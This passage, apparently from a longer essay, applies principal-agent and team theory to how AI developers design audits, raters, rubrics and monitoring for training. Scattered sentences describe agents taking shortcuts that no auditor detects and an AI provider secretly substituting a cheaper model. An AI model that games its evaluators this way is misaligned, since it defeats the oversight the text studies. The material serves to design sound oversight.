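It also assumes that an audit catches everything that matters. If an audit catches careless work only with probability d, the wage rises to c²/(qd²). Audits that miss half of all careless work must therefore cover four translations in fifteen, instead of one, to match the glance. If the translator can take a shortcut that no auditor ever notices, d is zero for that shortcut and no number of audits will deter it.

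The last column of the table concerns the size of the rewards. Under the formula c²/q, the publisher pays only for audited work. At an audit rate of one in fifteen, she pays 225c² for each translation that passes and nothing for the other fourteen. If the agent is risk-neutral, paying this way makes audits almost free. Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024), in *Contracts with Inspections*, note that the principal could inspect with a tiny probability ε and pay c/ε when she does. They consider this useless in practice, because few people would work for a minute chance of payment. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, prove that no best contract exists here, since the principal can always save by inspecting less and promising more.

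Saig and colleagues ensure that a best contract exists by requiring that pay without an inspection be at least as high as pay after one. In the square-root example, the publisher must then pay c²/q² to everyone she doesn't catch. At p = 0.6, audits are then better than the glance only if they cover more than about 26% of translations. A developer can leave unaudited outputs out of training, so the more favourable formula, which omits this requirement, seems the better guide for training.

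Random inspection can be worthwhile even when it can only remove pay. In an example from Ezra and colleagues, success is worth 1 to the principal. The agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a cost of 0.1, or make a full effort at a cost of 0.35, and he succeeds with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 1 respectively. Checking whether he made a full effort costs the principal 0.1. She earns at most 0.50 if she never inspects and 0.55 if she always does. If she inspects a third of the time and pays 0.375 for success, she earns about 0.59. Ezra and colleagues report 0.61 with a lower payment, but the agent would then be slightly better off doing nothing.

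The principal must also keep her promise to inspect. Once the threat of inspection has made the agent work, she expects every audit to find good work, so she has a reason to skip it. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* describes a remedy from a 1991 paper by Jost, in which the principal either carries out the inspection or pays the agent what it would have cost, so she saves nothing by skipping it. This is probably less of a problem for a developer, who can build random audits into the training code.

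### When to look again

The overseer does not have to decide in advance how closely to examine each output. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) study a principal who buys evidence gradually at a constant price and can stop at any time. They represent the evidence as a running score that wanders randomly around zero if the agent makes the effort she wants and drifts downwards if he makes less.

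Her best plan is to buy evidence until the score reaches either an upper or a lower threshold. She pays the base wage in both cases and adds a fixed bonus if the score reaches the upper threshold. If the thresholds are 3 and −1, an agent who makes the required effort receives the bonus a quarter of the time, and she buys 3 units of evidence on average. She never pays an intermediate amount for an intermediate score, because buying more evidence is a better use of her money.

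This result requires the agent's relative risk aversion, a standard measure, to exceed 1/2. Below 1/2, the principal can come as close as she likes to the first best by paying an enormous bonus with a tiny probability. Square-root satisfaction has a value of exactly 1/2, where neither theorem applies, so the audit figures above may be sensitive to small changes in the agent's attitude to risk.

A developer could apply the plan by asking one rater after another until one answer leads by a set number of votes. Close cases would need more votes than clear ones. But Georgiadis and Szentes assume that, given the agent's effort, each new piece of evidence is independent of the last, which isn't true of votes from raters who share a bias.

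Sometimes the principal gets a first signal for free and pays only for further evidence. Georgiadis and Szentes find that she should then buy more evidence only when the first signal falls in a middle range. They also describe a 1986 model by Dye in which she buys more only after a low first signal, whereas Chaigneau and colleagues, studying limited liability, found a reason to do so only after good results. When she should buy more depends on where the extra evidence is most likely to change what she pays the agent.

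In the square-root example, the choice of which translations to audit makes little difference. Suppose the editor glances at every translation with an accuracy of 0.6 and also audits a tenth of a careful translator's work. The average wage is 6c² if he audits only translations he first rejected, 6.25c² if he picks them at random and 6.4c² if he audits only those he first approved. The average wage is 15c² with glances alone and 10c² with audits alone, so using both lowers it much more than choosing which translations to audit.

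Saig and colleagues study selective checking by companies that buy text from AI providers. The provider's hidden action is its choice of model, and it can save money by quietly running a cheaper one. The buyer first checks something cheap to measure, such as the length of the response, and then decides whether to pay for a human or AI judge. In tests on question-answering and code-generation data, this adaptive approach did better than plans fixed in advance.

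Working out what to check can be too hard for a limited overseer. Saig and colleagues prove that finding even a roughly optimal plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. In their proof, the agent has many possible shortcuts, and the buyer can detect each one only by inspecting after one of two particular first results. She must find the smallest set of first results to inspect that covers every shortcut. The problem becomes manageable if there are few models to choose from, or if the two evaluations are independent and the buyer wants the most expensive model. In the latter case, the best contract pays for only one combination of first and second results.

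### When one bit is enough

If both parties are risk-neutral and the principal can impose only limited penalties, she may need just one bit from all her data to motivate the agent. Demougin and Fluet (1998) show in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem* that the best contract is then a fixed payment plus a single bonus, which she pays only for the strongest evidence of effort. The bonus equals C′(a)/h′(a), where C′(a) is the cost of slightly more effort and h′(a) is the resulting increase in the probability of winning the bonus.

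In one of their examples, a test consists of several independent checks and the agent earns the bonus only if he passes them all. Suppose a careful translation passes each of three checks with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.7, care costs 2, and pay cannot fall below zero. If the publisher pays a separate bonus for each check passed, she pays 9 on average, the same as if she used only one check. If she pays only for passing all three, the average falls to about 3.8. If she pays for passing at least two, it rises to about 10.3. The extra checks therefore save her money only if she combines them in the right way.

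A rubric with ten criteria could likewise reward only answers that meet all ten. The case for this is weaker in training because it depends on pay having a minimum. A model that rarely meets every criterion would also receive almost no reward, and its better failures would get no more than its worse ones. One faulty criterion that good answers fail would have a similar effect.

A coarse measure is not always a sign that the principal has chosen well. In *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance*, Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones (2023) let the agent choose what the principal observes and find that the agent, too, can achieve his best outcome with a signal that takes only two values.

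### Dividing attention between two tasks

An overseer with limited time must also decide which qualities to examine. Gil and Mondria (2008), in *Managerial Attention Allocation in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, study a manager whose employee has two tasks. She pays a separate bonus rate for measured performance on each task and divides a fixed monitoring capacity between them. If task i receives capacity k_i, the variance of the noise in its measure is 1/k_i^γ, where γ determines how quickly attention improves precision.

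Suppose that each unit of effort on either task is worth 1, and let r be the employee's aversion to risk. The best bonus rate for a task, which is also the effort the employee puts into it, is

1 / (1 + r/k_i^γ)

The joint surplus from the task (the combined gain to the manager and the employee) is half of this number. Therefore, the more closely the manager watches a task, the more strongly she should reward it.

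When r = 1 and γ = 2, a manager with a capacity of 1 should concentrate it on one task, which gives a surplus of 0.25, compared with 0.20 from an even split. With a capacity of 2, she should split it evenly, for a surplus of 0.50 instead of 0.40. The even split becomes better at a capacity of about 1.4. Below that level, a manager who splits her capacity measures both tasks too poorly to reward either strongly.

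Concentrating attention works better here because with γ = 2, doubling attention quadruples precision. That might describe an expert who must study a subject before her judgements are of much use. With independent raters, however, twice as many ratings give only twice the precision, so γ = 1. Dividing a capacity of 1 then gives a surplus of 0.33, compared with 0.25 from concentrating it. Gil and Mondria also find that the manager should always divide her attention equally if the tasks are such strong complements that neither is worth anything without the other.

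If the manager does concentrate on one task, the measure of the other becomes infinitely noisy, so the best bonus for that other task is zero and the employee puts no effort into it. Gil and Mondria point out that this result depends on their assumption that an unwatched task has no usable measure. If some minimum precision remained, the manager would still pay a small bonus and the employee would still make some effort. They knew of no direct evidence on how managers combine attention with incentives.

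Li and Yang reach a different conclusion about a manager who needs good work on both tasks. In their simulation, a cashier must scan accurately and be friendly to customers. When better scanner data makes accuracy easier to measure, the manager should shift resources towards collecting customer feedback, because the cashier is more tempted to neglect friendliness than scanning.

The employee in Gil and Mondria's model also knows how the manager has divided her attention before he starts work. If she instead chose at random afterwards which task to focus on, he could not safely neglect either one, for the same reason that random audits work.

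In their model, the employee neglects the unwatched task only because nobody pays for it. Effort on one task doesn't make the other harder, so rewarding the watched task doesn't reduce effort on the unwatched one. A language model starts with abilities from earlier training, so a quality that nobody rates would stay roughly where it was rather than fall to zero, unless training on the rated qualities changed it too.

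## The view that some informative evaluations are not worth using

Some economists argue that an overseer should leave certain informative signals unused, whereas coarse grading and selective checking both assume that she wants all the evidence she can get. Holmström's proof assumes that the principal gets the signal for free, can tie pay to it in any way she likes, can write a contract of any length and can keep every promise in it. Any of these assumptions may fail for a limited principal, and each failure gives her a different reason to ignore a signal. Only some of these reasons apply to a team that trains a model with a reward rule fixed in advance.

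### The first small amount of accuracy

In *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984), Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz studied a decision-maker who observes a signal and then acts. Let θ measure how much information the signal carries, with θ = 0 for none, and let V(θ) be the average payoff from the best decision. They proved that the slope of V at θ = 0 is zero under two conditions. The probabilities of the possible signals must change smoothly as θ rises from zero, and the best decision must move gradually away from a₀, the best decision without information. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, give a short version of the argument:

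V′(0) = Σ_s P(s) × u(a₀, s) × Σ_y q′(y | s) = 0

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, u is the payoff, and q′(y | s) is the rate at which the probability of signal y in that state changes as θ rises. The probabilities of all the signals in a state add up to one, so these changes add up to zero. Informally, a faint signal moves the decision only slightly and is only slightly more likely to move it the right way than the wrong way, so the gain is the product of two small numbers.

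If information is ever useful, it must therefore have increasing returns over some range. Buyers will want either a substantial amount of information or none, and their demand will jump when the price falls far enough.

Singh (1985), in *Monitoring and Hierarchies*, applied the idea to a principal and an agent. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, credit Singh with showing that, under mild conditions, the first information has zero marginal value before subtracting its cost. Chade and Schlee's theorem covers a single decision-maker, and they do not expect extending it to principals and agents to be simple.

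The proofreader in the larger translation job is an example. Let e be the gap between his approval rates for careful and careless work, which was 0.1 when he approved 55% of careful work and 45% of careless work. A bet of size t on his verdict saves the publisher about 1.6et and costs her about 0.2t². The best bet is 4e, and her net gain is about 3.2e². This gain is positive for every e above zero, as Holmström proved, but its slope at e = 0 is zero. If the proofreader's fee is proportional to his accuracy above chance, the fee therefore exceeds the gain whenever e is small enough. The table assumes a fee of 0.01 for each percentage point of accuracy above 50%.

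| Proofreader's accuracy | Gain to the publisher | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 55% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 0.20 |

At these prices, the publisher should turn down the proofreader who is right 55% of the time and hire one who is right 60% of the time, even though the second charges twice as much.

The case against weak raters is even stronger when the publisher has no other signal. The wage formula for quick checks, c²p/(2p − 1)², gives an average wage of 1,275c² for a rater who is right 51% of the time, 15c² at 60% and about 1.4c² at 90%. If careful work is worth 20c² more to her than careless work, she does better to pay nothing and accept careless work unless her single rater is right more than about 59% of the time.

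### Paying for accuracy or paying for ratings

These examples vary the accuracy of a single rater, but a publisher can also buy more ratings of the same quality. If she collects verdicts from a hundred independent raters who are each right 51% of the time, and sets pay by the number who approve, the average wage falls from the 1,275c² she would pay with one such rater to about 17c². That is close to the 15c² she would pay with one rater who is right 60% of the time. A rater whose accuracy is ten times as far above chance is therefore worth about a hundred of the others.

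Chade and Schlee make the same distinction with two signals about an unknown quantity s, where ε is random noise:

y = s + ε/√θ  and  y = θs + ε

In the first signal, θ works like the number of independent observations, so doubling it halves the variance of the noise. The theorem does not apply here because even a small θ separates the possible values of s quickly. In the second, θ works like the sensitivity of a single instrument, and the first increase in θ has no marginal value. These signals correspond to Gil and Mondria's two cases, in which doubling attention either doubled or quadrupled precision.

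Chade and Schlee prove that if the value of information minus its cost does not have a single peak, relabelling θ will not give it one. The way the cost rises with the information the buyer gets does matter. In Georgiadis and Szentes's model the principal pays the same price for each independent signal, while in Li and Yang's the principal pays for the amount of information in the grades. When careful and careless work are equally common, a verdict that is right 51% of the time carries about 0.0003 bits of information about whether the work was careful, and one that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits. A price per bit therefore treats weak raters much like a price per rating does.

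Measuring information by the number of ratings does not guarantee diminishing returns, though. Chade and Schlee construct a decision problem in which each further observation is worth more than the last. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that the returns to information diminish everywhere under one natural measure, but almost never do under another.

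The theorem also fails for some faint signals that a training team might use. One exception is when two decisions look equally good beforehand, because slight evidence is then enough to switch from one to the other. Suppose a developer must choose between two finished models that look equally promising, and one is better by an amount D. A verdict that is right with probability p raises the expected quality of her choice by (p − ½)D, so each percentage point of accuracy above 50%, including the first, adds the same amount.

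Another exception is a signal that rarely appears but is conclusive when it does, such as a random audit. In the larger translation job, suppose the publisher audits one translation in a hundred and pays nothing for careless work that she catches. This saves her about 0.08 on a wage bill of 20, more than twice the gain from a proofreader who checks everything and is right 55% of the time. If she audits half as many translations, she saves half as much, so even a small amount of auditing has value. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a test for zero marginal value that depends only on the signal, not on the buyer's preferences.

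Fixing the reward rule in advance does not reduce the cost of ratings, so this argument does apply to a training team. It applies most clearly to expertise. A rater who does not understand a proof can do little better than guess, and his first hours of studying the field may not change that. Buying more ratings is different if the raters' errors are independent. By Lambert's estimates, one human judgement costs as much as at least a hundred from a strong model, but judgements from the same model share many errors.

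### Pay that rises in a straight line

Many real contracts pay only a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. Under such contracts, even a signal that reveals effort perfectly can be useless.

Suppose careful translations always receive three stars, while careless ones receive one star or five with equal probability. The publisher could motivate the translator by paying him only for three-star work. A bonus per star gives him no reason to be careful, because he averages three stars either way. Comparing translations doesn't reward care either. A three-star translation beats a one-star translation and loses to a five-star one, so careful work beats careless work half the time.

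Accounting researchers have studied linear pay for work with several qualities. In *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (1994), Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie examine how far a measure rewards the agent's tasks in the proportions the principal values, a property they call congruity. Srikant Datar, Susan Kulp and Richard Lambert (not the Lambert who wrote the book on human feedback) show in *Balancing Performance Measures* (2001) that the best linear contract minimises the sum of two losses. In the simplest case, where the cost of effort on each task is half its square, the sum is

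½ × Σ (b_i − e_i)² + ½ × r × (variance of pay)

Here b_i is the value of a unit of effort on task i, e_i is the effort the contract induces, and r is the agent's risk aversion.

Suppose a publisher employs a risk-neutral translator, and accuracy, completeness and clarity are each worth 1 per unit of effort. An existing rating reports the sum of accuracy and completeness. With a bonus rate of 1, the translator puts one unit of effort into accuracy, one into completeness and none into clarity. If the publisher then gets a perfect measure of accuracy alone, it should give that measure no weight, because accuracy already gets the right amount of effort. The loss from neglecting clarity would stay at ½. A measure of clarity, even a noisy one, would remove that loss.

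A measure of something the publisher doesn't value can also be worth using. Suppose she cares only about accuracy, but the rating rises equally with accuracy and with padding. The best bonus rate is then ½, and the joint surplus is ¼. If she can also measure padding, she can raise the bonus rate to 1 and deduct 1 for each unit of padding, which doubles the surplus to ½.

Training maximises average reward, but a training team does not have to accept the linear restriction. It can calculate the reward from the ratings however it likes, for example by giving full marks only to three-star answers, though it would have to know what the stars mean to do that. A team that adds up weighted rubric criteria has chosen a linear rule. It should then judge a new criterion by what the existing score leaves out, because a very accurate check on something the score already rewards properly may add nothing.

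### Contracts too complex to write

Other economists ask when a contract should leave out relevant facts because the world is too complex. In *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999), Ilya Segal considers a buyer and a seller who may invest in their relationship before they know which of many possible goods they will want to trade. They can describe each good only after the uncertainty is resolved, and they cannot commit not to renegotiate. Segal proves that as the number of possible goods grows, the advantage of the best contract over no contract shrinks towards zero.

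*Unforeseen contingencies and incomplete contracts* places this result among a few highly structured cases in which the best complete contract looks incomplete. Others found that the result depends on how the parties bargain. Lyon and Rasmusen (2001), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, respond to a closely related model by Oliver Hart and John Moore, in which one party can extort money by threatening an action that would hurt both. They find that without such threats, a simple option to buy achieves the first best however complex the environment is. Evans (2005), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, reaches a similar conclusion for a model that includes Segal's, by treating renegotiation as bargaining with no fixed end.

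Segal's argument is weak when applied to a training team, because the model can't undermine the team's promises by renegotiating the reward rule. The team may revise the rule between training runs, but that is its own decision.

*Describability and Agency Problems* (Anderlini and Felli, 1996) studies a limit closer to the one that rubric writers face. Everyone in the model, including the court, can observe the agent's action and its outcome. The only obstacle is that a written contract must be finite. The model treats an action as a possibly endless list of characteristics, each present or absent. The contract can instruct the court to check some characteristics, then others depending on what it finds, but it must finish checking after a finite number of steps.

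This restriction is mild if small changes in the action cause only small changes in its consequences and in how the parties value them. Anderlini and Felli prove that a finite contract can then come as close as the parties like to the one they would choose without the restriction. The proof fails if there is a sudden jump at a point that a finite text can't describe exactly. In one of their examples, the principal's preferences have such a jump, and the best written contract ignores both actions and outcomes, at a substantial loss. In another, the jump is in how actions produce outcomes, and the parties lose almost nothing by paying for the outcome alone. When the agent's preferences jump as well and outcomes are partly random, the best written contract can take the form of Holmström's, even though nothing is hidden.

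This assumption partly holds in training, because every rubric and reward model is finite. If an essay gets gradually better as its argument improves, adding criteria should bring its score closer to what the team wants. A long proof with one wrong sign is a harder case, since it shares nearly all its characteristics with a correct one. For such a proof, the team might do better to test the result than to lengthen the rubric.

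Later work makes contract detail costly instead of limiting it. In Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2023), the principal pays to specify which circumstances the contract depends on, and the best contract is then incomplete, according to *Complete Contracts under Incomplete Information* (Curello, Lyu and Zhang, 2024). The principal in Curello and colleagues' model has no such cost, and she sets the agent's pay using everything she learns afterwards about his circumstances. She still gains by not telling him everything beforehand. In their example, a platform hires an influencer to promote a product and can predict the size of the audience. Keeping the prediction secret saves the platform 0.82 in incentive costs, while revealing it would gain the platform 0.43 from better-matched effort.

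A more detailed scoring rule takes a training team more work, because somebody must write each criterion and run a judge on it. That is a reason to drop criteria that rarely change the score, but a team that fixes the rule in advance can write it once and use it for every answer.

### Overseers who cannot keep their promises

Evidence can lose its value, or even do harm, when the agent has to guess how the principal will respond to it.

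Halac and Prat (2016), in *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance*, model a manager who can recognise good work only while she understands what her worker does. Their example is a chief operating officer who learns about a division's problems and then loses her grasp of them as other matters take up her time. This understanding breaks down at random, and she can restore it at a cost, but the worker sees neither the breakdown nor the repair. His best effort is

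a = μ × x × b

where x is his belief that she is paying attention, b is the value of recognition to him, and μ determines how quickly effort leads to recognition when she is.

If μb = 0.8, the worker makes an effort of 0.8 just after the manager recognises him, when he is sure she is paying attention. As time passes without recognition he becomes less sure, both because her attention may have lapsed and because the lack of recognition suggests that it has. When his belief x that she is paying attention falls to one half, his effort is 0.4. Recognition is then half as likely even if she is paying attention, so the relationship becomes harder to repair. The manager invests as his belief falls, but too little to stop the decline, and her investment eventually falls too. Halac and Prat find no such decline when the manager mainly recognises bad performance.

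Zhu (2018), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, finds a stronger effect when the principal observes the agent privately and his contract depends on what she chooses to report. Suppose an alarm sounds on 90% of the days when a worker shirks and 50% of the days when he works. Shirking makes the alarm much more likely, but the alarm is weak evidence of shirking on any given day. Zhu shows that adding information with these two properties to a good monitoring system can reduce the agent's effort under the best contract to zero, because the principal cannot commit to not being too tough on him. This result is the opposite of the informativeness principle, and it depends on the principal's discretion over what she reports.

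Neither assumption holds for a team that writes its reward rule into the training code. The rule scores each answer the same way whatever the team would now prefer, and the team saves nothing by withholding reward. The update also depends on the reward the policy receives and doesn't require a belief about whether anyone is watching. If raters become careless, their ratings get noisier and learning slows. When they pay attention again, training should recover without the long period of mistrust that Halac and Prat describe.

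The other way to lose commitment is to have no contract. In Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, a worker receives a fixed wage today and works to impress the employers who will set his wage tomorrow. They pay him what they think his talent is worth. His effort satisfies

covariance of talent and f_a/f = marginal cost of effort

where f_a/f is the likelihood ratio from Holmström's contract.

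Suppose performance is the sum of talent, effort and noise, talent and noise are normally distributed, and the worker does not discount the future. The covariance is the variance of talent divided by the combined variance of talent and noise. If both variances are 1, it equals 0.5. Cutting the variance of the noise to 0.25 raises it to 0.8, so a more precise measure makes him work harder.

But if employers also see an aptitude test that his effort can't affect, and it cuts the variance of their beliefs about his talent from 1 to 0.25, they learn less from his performance. The covariance falls to 0.2, and he works less. The same test would be valuable in a contract, because it would help the principal tell whether a good performance was due to effort or talent. Dewatripont and colleagues also give the example of an exam, where reporting only "pass" or "fail" gives employers less information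 than reporting the grade but can motivate students near the threshold more strongly.

This result doesn't carry over to a policy in training, which receives its reward under a rule and has no future wage that depends on its reputation. It fits AI companies better, since customers may judge a company's next model partly by how the last one performed.

### A simulated principal who pays for attention

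Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, combined an expensive overseer with learned agents. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated manager who sets wages and simulated workers who respond to them. The manager maximises

her payoff − λ × (information she uses, in bits)

where λ is the price of attention. If her wages ignore an observation, she pays nothing for it. If they vary closely with it, she pays more. The simulation can also charge different prices for different sources, such as a worker's output and his effort.

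With one decision and free attention, the wages matched standard theory's predictions. When attention was costly, the manager chose simpler wages and earned less, while the workers were better off. The cost of attention affected wages more when workers tended to choose their effort badly.

In the longer simulations, which had several workers, the results depended on what the manager ignored. Inattention to output closed the wage gaps between more and less able workers. Inattention to effort led workers to work harder for almost no extra pay. Mu and colleagues describe this as a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

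The price of attention in this model corresponds to the money or computation that each judgement requires in training. The simulated manager also pays wages out of her own payoff, but a training team does not pay reward out of its own. The team can therefore weigh the cost of information against the samples, computing time and bad behaviour that a better signal would save, but not against wages.

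## What team theory says about dividing evaluation among limited evaluators

Developers spread the evaluation of a model over many evaluators. Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s onwards, is about how such a group should divide its information and decisions. In a dictionary entry, Radner (2018) defines a team as a number of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. The hidden-action problem doesn't arise when interests are shared, so the theory applies most directly to how evaluators work with one another. Its advice may not hold when they judge an agent who wants a high score.

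### The Marschak-Radner model

Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, set out the model in a survey of the field. Chance picks a state of the world x, with known probabilities. Member i observes only a signal y_i = η_i(x) and then takes an action a_i = α_i(y_i). The function η_i describes what he gets to see, and α_i is his decision rule. All the members share one payoff, ω, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions. Given their signals, they want the rules that maximise the average payoff:

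E[ω(x, α_1(y_1), …, α_n(y_n))]

If two editors split a manual between them, x is the full text, y_i is the half editor i reads, a_i is his verdict, and ω is the value of the two verdicts to the publisher.

Because team members share a payoff, better information for any member never lowers the team's best payoff. An editor who used to read five chapters and now reads six can ignore the sixth and apply his old rule to the other five, so the team can do at least as well as before. This can fail when people have different interests. In Dewatripont and colleagues' model, for example, the aptitude test made the worker try less hard.

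The best set of rules must also be optimal person by person, meaning that no member could raise the payoff by changing his own rule while the others kept theirs. But a set can be optimal person by person without being the best. Suppose the publisher gains 2 if both editors use a new checklist, 1 if both use the old one and nothing if they use different ones. When both use the old checklist, neither can raise the payoff by switching alone. Similarly, a developer who revises the instructions for one group of raters at a time could end up with instructions that no single revision would improve, even though a better set exists.

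Garicano and Prat note that this trap disappears if the payoff is concave and differentiable in the actions, which roughly means that it changes smoothly and has a single peak. Radner showed in an early paper that the best rules are even linear if the payoff is quadratic and all the random quantities are normally distributed. But *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, recalls that even simple team problems soon became intractable for the team's designer.

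### When to call on the others

Marschak and Radner also modelled management by exception, in which members work alone until one of them sees something unusual. Each member j has a set R_j of emergency signals. If any member's signal is in his set, they all meet, at a fixed cost F, and act on their combined information. Otherwise, each member acts on his own signal. The team chooses the sets to get the most from its meetings.

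Suppose two editors each check one half of a manual. In 10% of manuals, the first half changes the meaning of a technical term, and in 50%, independently, the second half relies on the old meaning. A manual is faulty only if both happen, which is 5% of the time. The editors lose 1 point for a wrong verdict and 0.2 points for a meeting. If they never meet and accept every manual, they lose 0.05 points on average. If they always meet, they lose 0.2. If they meet whenever the second editor sees the old meaning, they lose 0.1 on average. If they meet only when the first editor sees a changed meaning, they lose 0.02 on average and catch every fault.

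The first editor should therefore call the meetings, because his signal is rare and makes his colleague's information valuable. But an editor told to report only faults would never mention a changed meaning, because it is not a fault in itself.

Exceptions can also go to an expert. In a model by Garicano that the survey describes, workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to a manager who has learned the unusual ones. The manager can support

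1 / (h × share of problems the workers cannot solve)

workers, where h is the time she needs per question, relative to the time a worker spends on one problem. If raters can settle 90% of cases and h is 0.5, one expert can support 20 raters. If better instructions let them settle 95%, she can support 40. This assumes that raters recognise the cases they cannot judge. A rater who confidently mistakes fluent prose for accurate prose would not call her.

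### Reading one part each

Suppose each of ten editors reads one chapter of a ten-chapter manual. If the manual's quality is the sum of the chapters' qualities, each editor's best verdict depends only on his own chapter, and the editors gain nothing by meeting. The publisher gets the same score that one editor would have given after reading everything, in about a tenth of the time.

The result changes if faults appear only when the parts are put together. Suppose a careful translator uses either metric or imperial units throughout a manual, each with probability ½, while a careless one chooses afresh for each half. Each of two editors, who reads one half, sees metric units half the time in either case. By Holmström's test, neither half is informative alone, because its likelihood ratio is always 1. But the halves always agree if the translator was careful and agree only half the time if he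 was careless, so together they are informative.

Whether the publisher can use this evidence depends on what she asks the editors. If each grades the quality of his half, both give full marks to a manual with mixed units, and no payment based on those grades can reward consistency. If each instead reports which units he saw, which is still only one bit, the publisher can withhold payment unless the reports match. She can then secure care at an average wage of 4c², by Li and Yang's formula.

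But she has to know in advance that units matter. If she does not know what might clash, some editor has to read both chapters in each pair. Ten chapters form 45 pairs, and ten editors who read two chapters each can cover only ten of them. To cover all 45, the publisher could sort the chapters into five groups of two and give each editor a different two of the groups. Each editor then reads four chapters, for a total of 40 chapter-readings, whereas one editor with enough time could cover every pair by reading each of the ten chapters once.

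The publisher can reduce this reading by choosing carefully where to divide the manual. Garicano and Prat report Jacques Crémer's result that a firm should group its units into divisions so that transfers between divisions are as predictable as possible. This is because only people in the same division can respond to surprises together. By analogy, chapters that depend on each other in unpredictable ways should go to the same editor. This is easier for a manual than for a long mathematical proof, in which any step may rely on any earlier one.

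### Two opinions on the same part

A publisher with spare editors can also have two of them read the same chapter, but she then needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Garicano and Prat describe a 1986 model by Sah and Stiglitz that compares two such rules. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. If one evaluator approves with probability s, two independent ones approve with probability s² in a hierarchy and 2s − s² in a polyarchy. The table assumes that each editor approves 80% of good chapters and 30% of bad ones.

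| Rule | Good chapters accepted | Bad chapters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One editor | 80% | 30% |
| Both must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Either may approve | 96% | 51% |

Requiring both approvals suits a publisher for whom a bad chapter is much worse than a delayed good one. The rule becomes very strict as the number of checks grows. If ten editors independently check one chapter each, and each wrongly rejects 5% of flawless chapters, a flawless ten-chapter manual passes only 60% of the time.

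A second editor helps only if the two make different mistakes. According to the survey, Prat found that team members should have the same information if their actions are complements, as in an army, and different information if their actions are substitutes, as in a search. Looking for faults is a search, so editors should have different information. Two editors who each find 60% of the faults will together find 84% if their misses are unrelated, but only 60% if they miss the same ones. Running the same AI judge twice is therefore a poor substitute for adding a different one. Raters whose grades are averaged need to agree on what the grades mean, which is a reason to share a scale even if they look for different faults.

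### Time and delay

Garicano and Prat consider it the main weakness of team theory that it gives the benefit of an information structure but not its cost. Later models add the cost. Geanakoplos and Milgrom (1988), in *A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention*, let managers choose what to know as well as what to do. Their firm divides resources among production units whose costs it does not know exactly. In the survey's version, a manager of ability θ who studies a unit for time τ observes

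true cost + ε/(θτ)

where ε is a random error. Doubling the time halves the error.

Suppose a day spent studying one unit gives a cost estimate with an error variance of 1, the same as the variance of the initial uncertainty about each unit's cost. A manager who spends a quarter of a day on each of four units removes only about 6% of that uncertainty. Two managers with two units each remove 20%, and four managers with one unit each remove 50%. In a hierarchy, the top manager divides the resources among groups of units using a rough estimate. The managers below her study their own groups more closely and divide each share further, so each decision gets more study than one person could give it.

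Firms in this model hire fewer managers when managers' wages are high and more when information is valuable. They hire the most when managers are moderately able, because poor managers are not worth their wages and a few excellent ones can do all the work. A lead evaluator could similarly decide how much to check each section of a long output and leave the details to others. With this kind of error, checking a section only briefly has very little value (an instance of the effect that Radner and Stiglitz found), so she should check fewer sections more thoroughly.

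Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, studies how quickly an organisation can combine what its members know. He models managers as processors of limited capacity whose basic task is adding numbers. A processor takes one unit of time to add a number to its running total, so it takes four units to add four numbers. Two processors can each add two numbers in two units, and one then adds the other's total to its own in a third. This saves one unit of time but raises the total work from four units to five. In the fastest arrangements, even the processor at the top handles raw data, because it would otherwise be idle while the others worked.

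With as many processors as they can use, organisations need at least

1 + log₂ N

units of time to add N numbers. They can therefore add 1,024 numbers in 11 units instead of 1,024. But the delay keeps growing with the amount of data, however many processors there are, which Radner calls the "iron law of delay". He concludes that in all but the smallest organisations, it would be inefficient for every decision to use all the available information. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, add that delay crowds out recent information, which is a disadvantage of size. A large panel of raters might similarly finish judging a model's answers after training has already changed the model.

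Parallel addition suits separable quality because the processors can add chapter scores in any order. The same method works for any other operation that can be done in any order. For example, editors could report whether their chapters use "metric", "imperial" or "mixed" units, and these reports could be merged along the way. But no arrangement of processors can detect a clash of units from the sum of the chapter scores.

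### Judging averages over a long period

Radner also found a way for a principal to manage without closely inspecting any single job. In *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, Radner (1981) proved that if a relationship lasts for a fixed and large enough number of periods, both sides can get nearly the average payoff of an efficient agreement, and neither can gain more than a tiny amount by breaking it. In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) extended the idea to an endless relationship in which both sides value the future somewhat less than the present.

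In the later model, the principal pays a flat wage for R periods, whatever happens, and then counts the successes. The agent passes the review if

successes ≥ R × â − B

where â is the probability of success with efficient effort and B is a margin for bad luck. If he passes, a new review period begins. If he fails, the two sides go back to the ordinary one-period contract for M periods before they start again.

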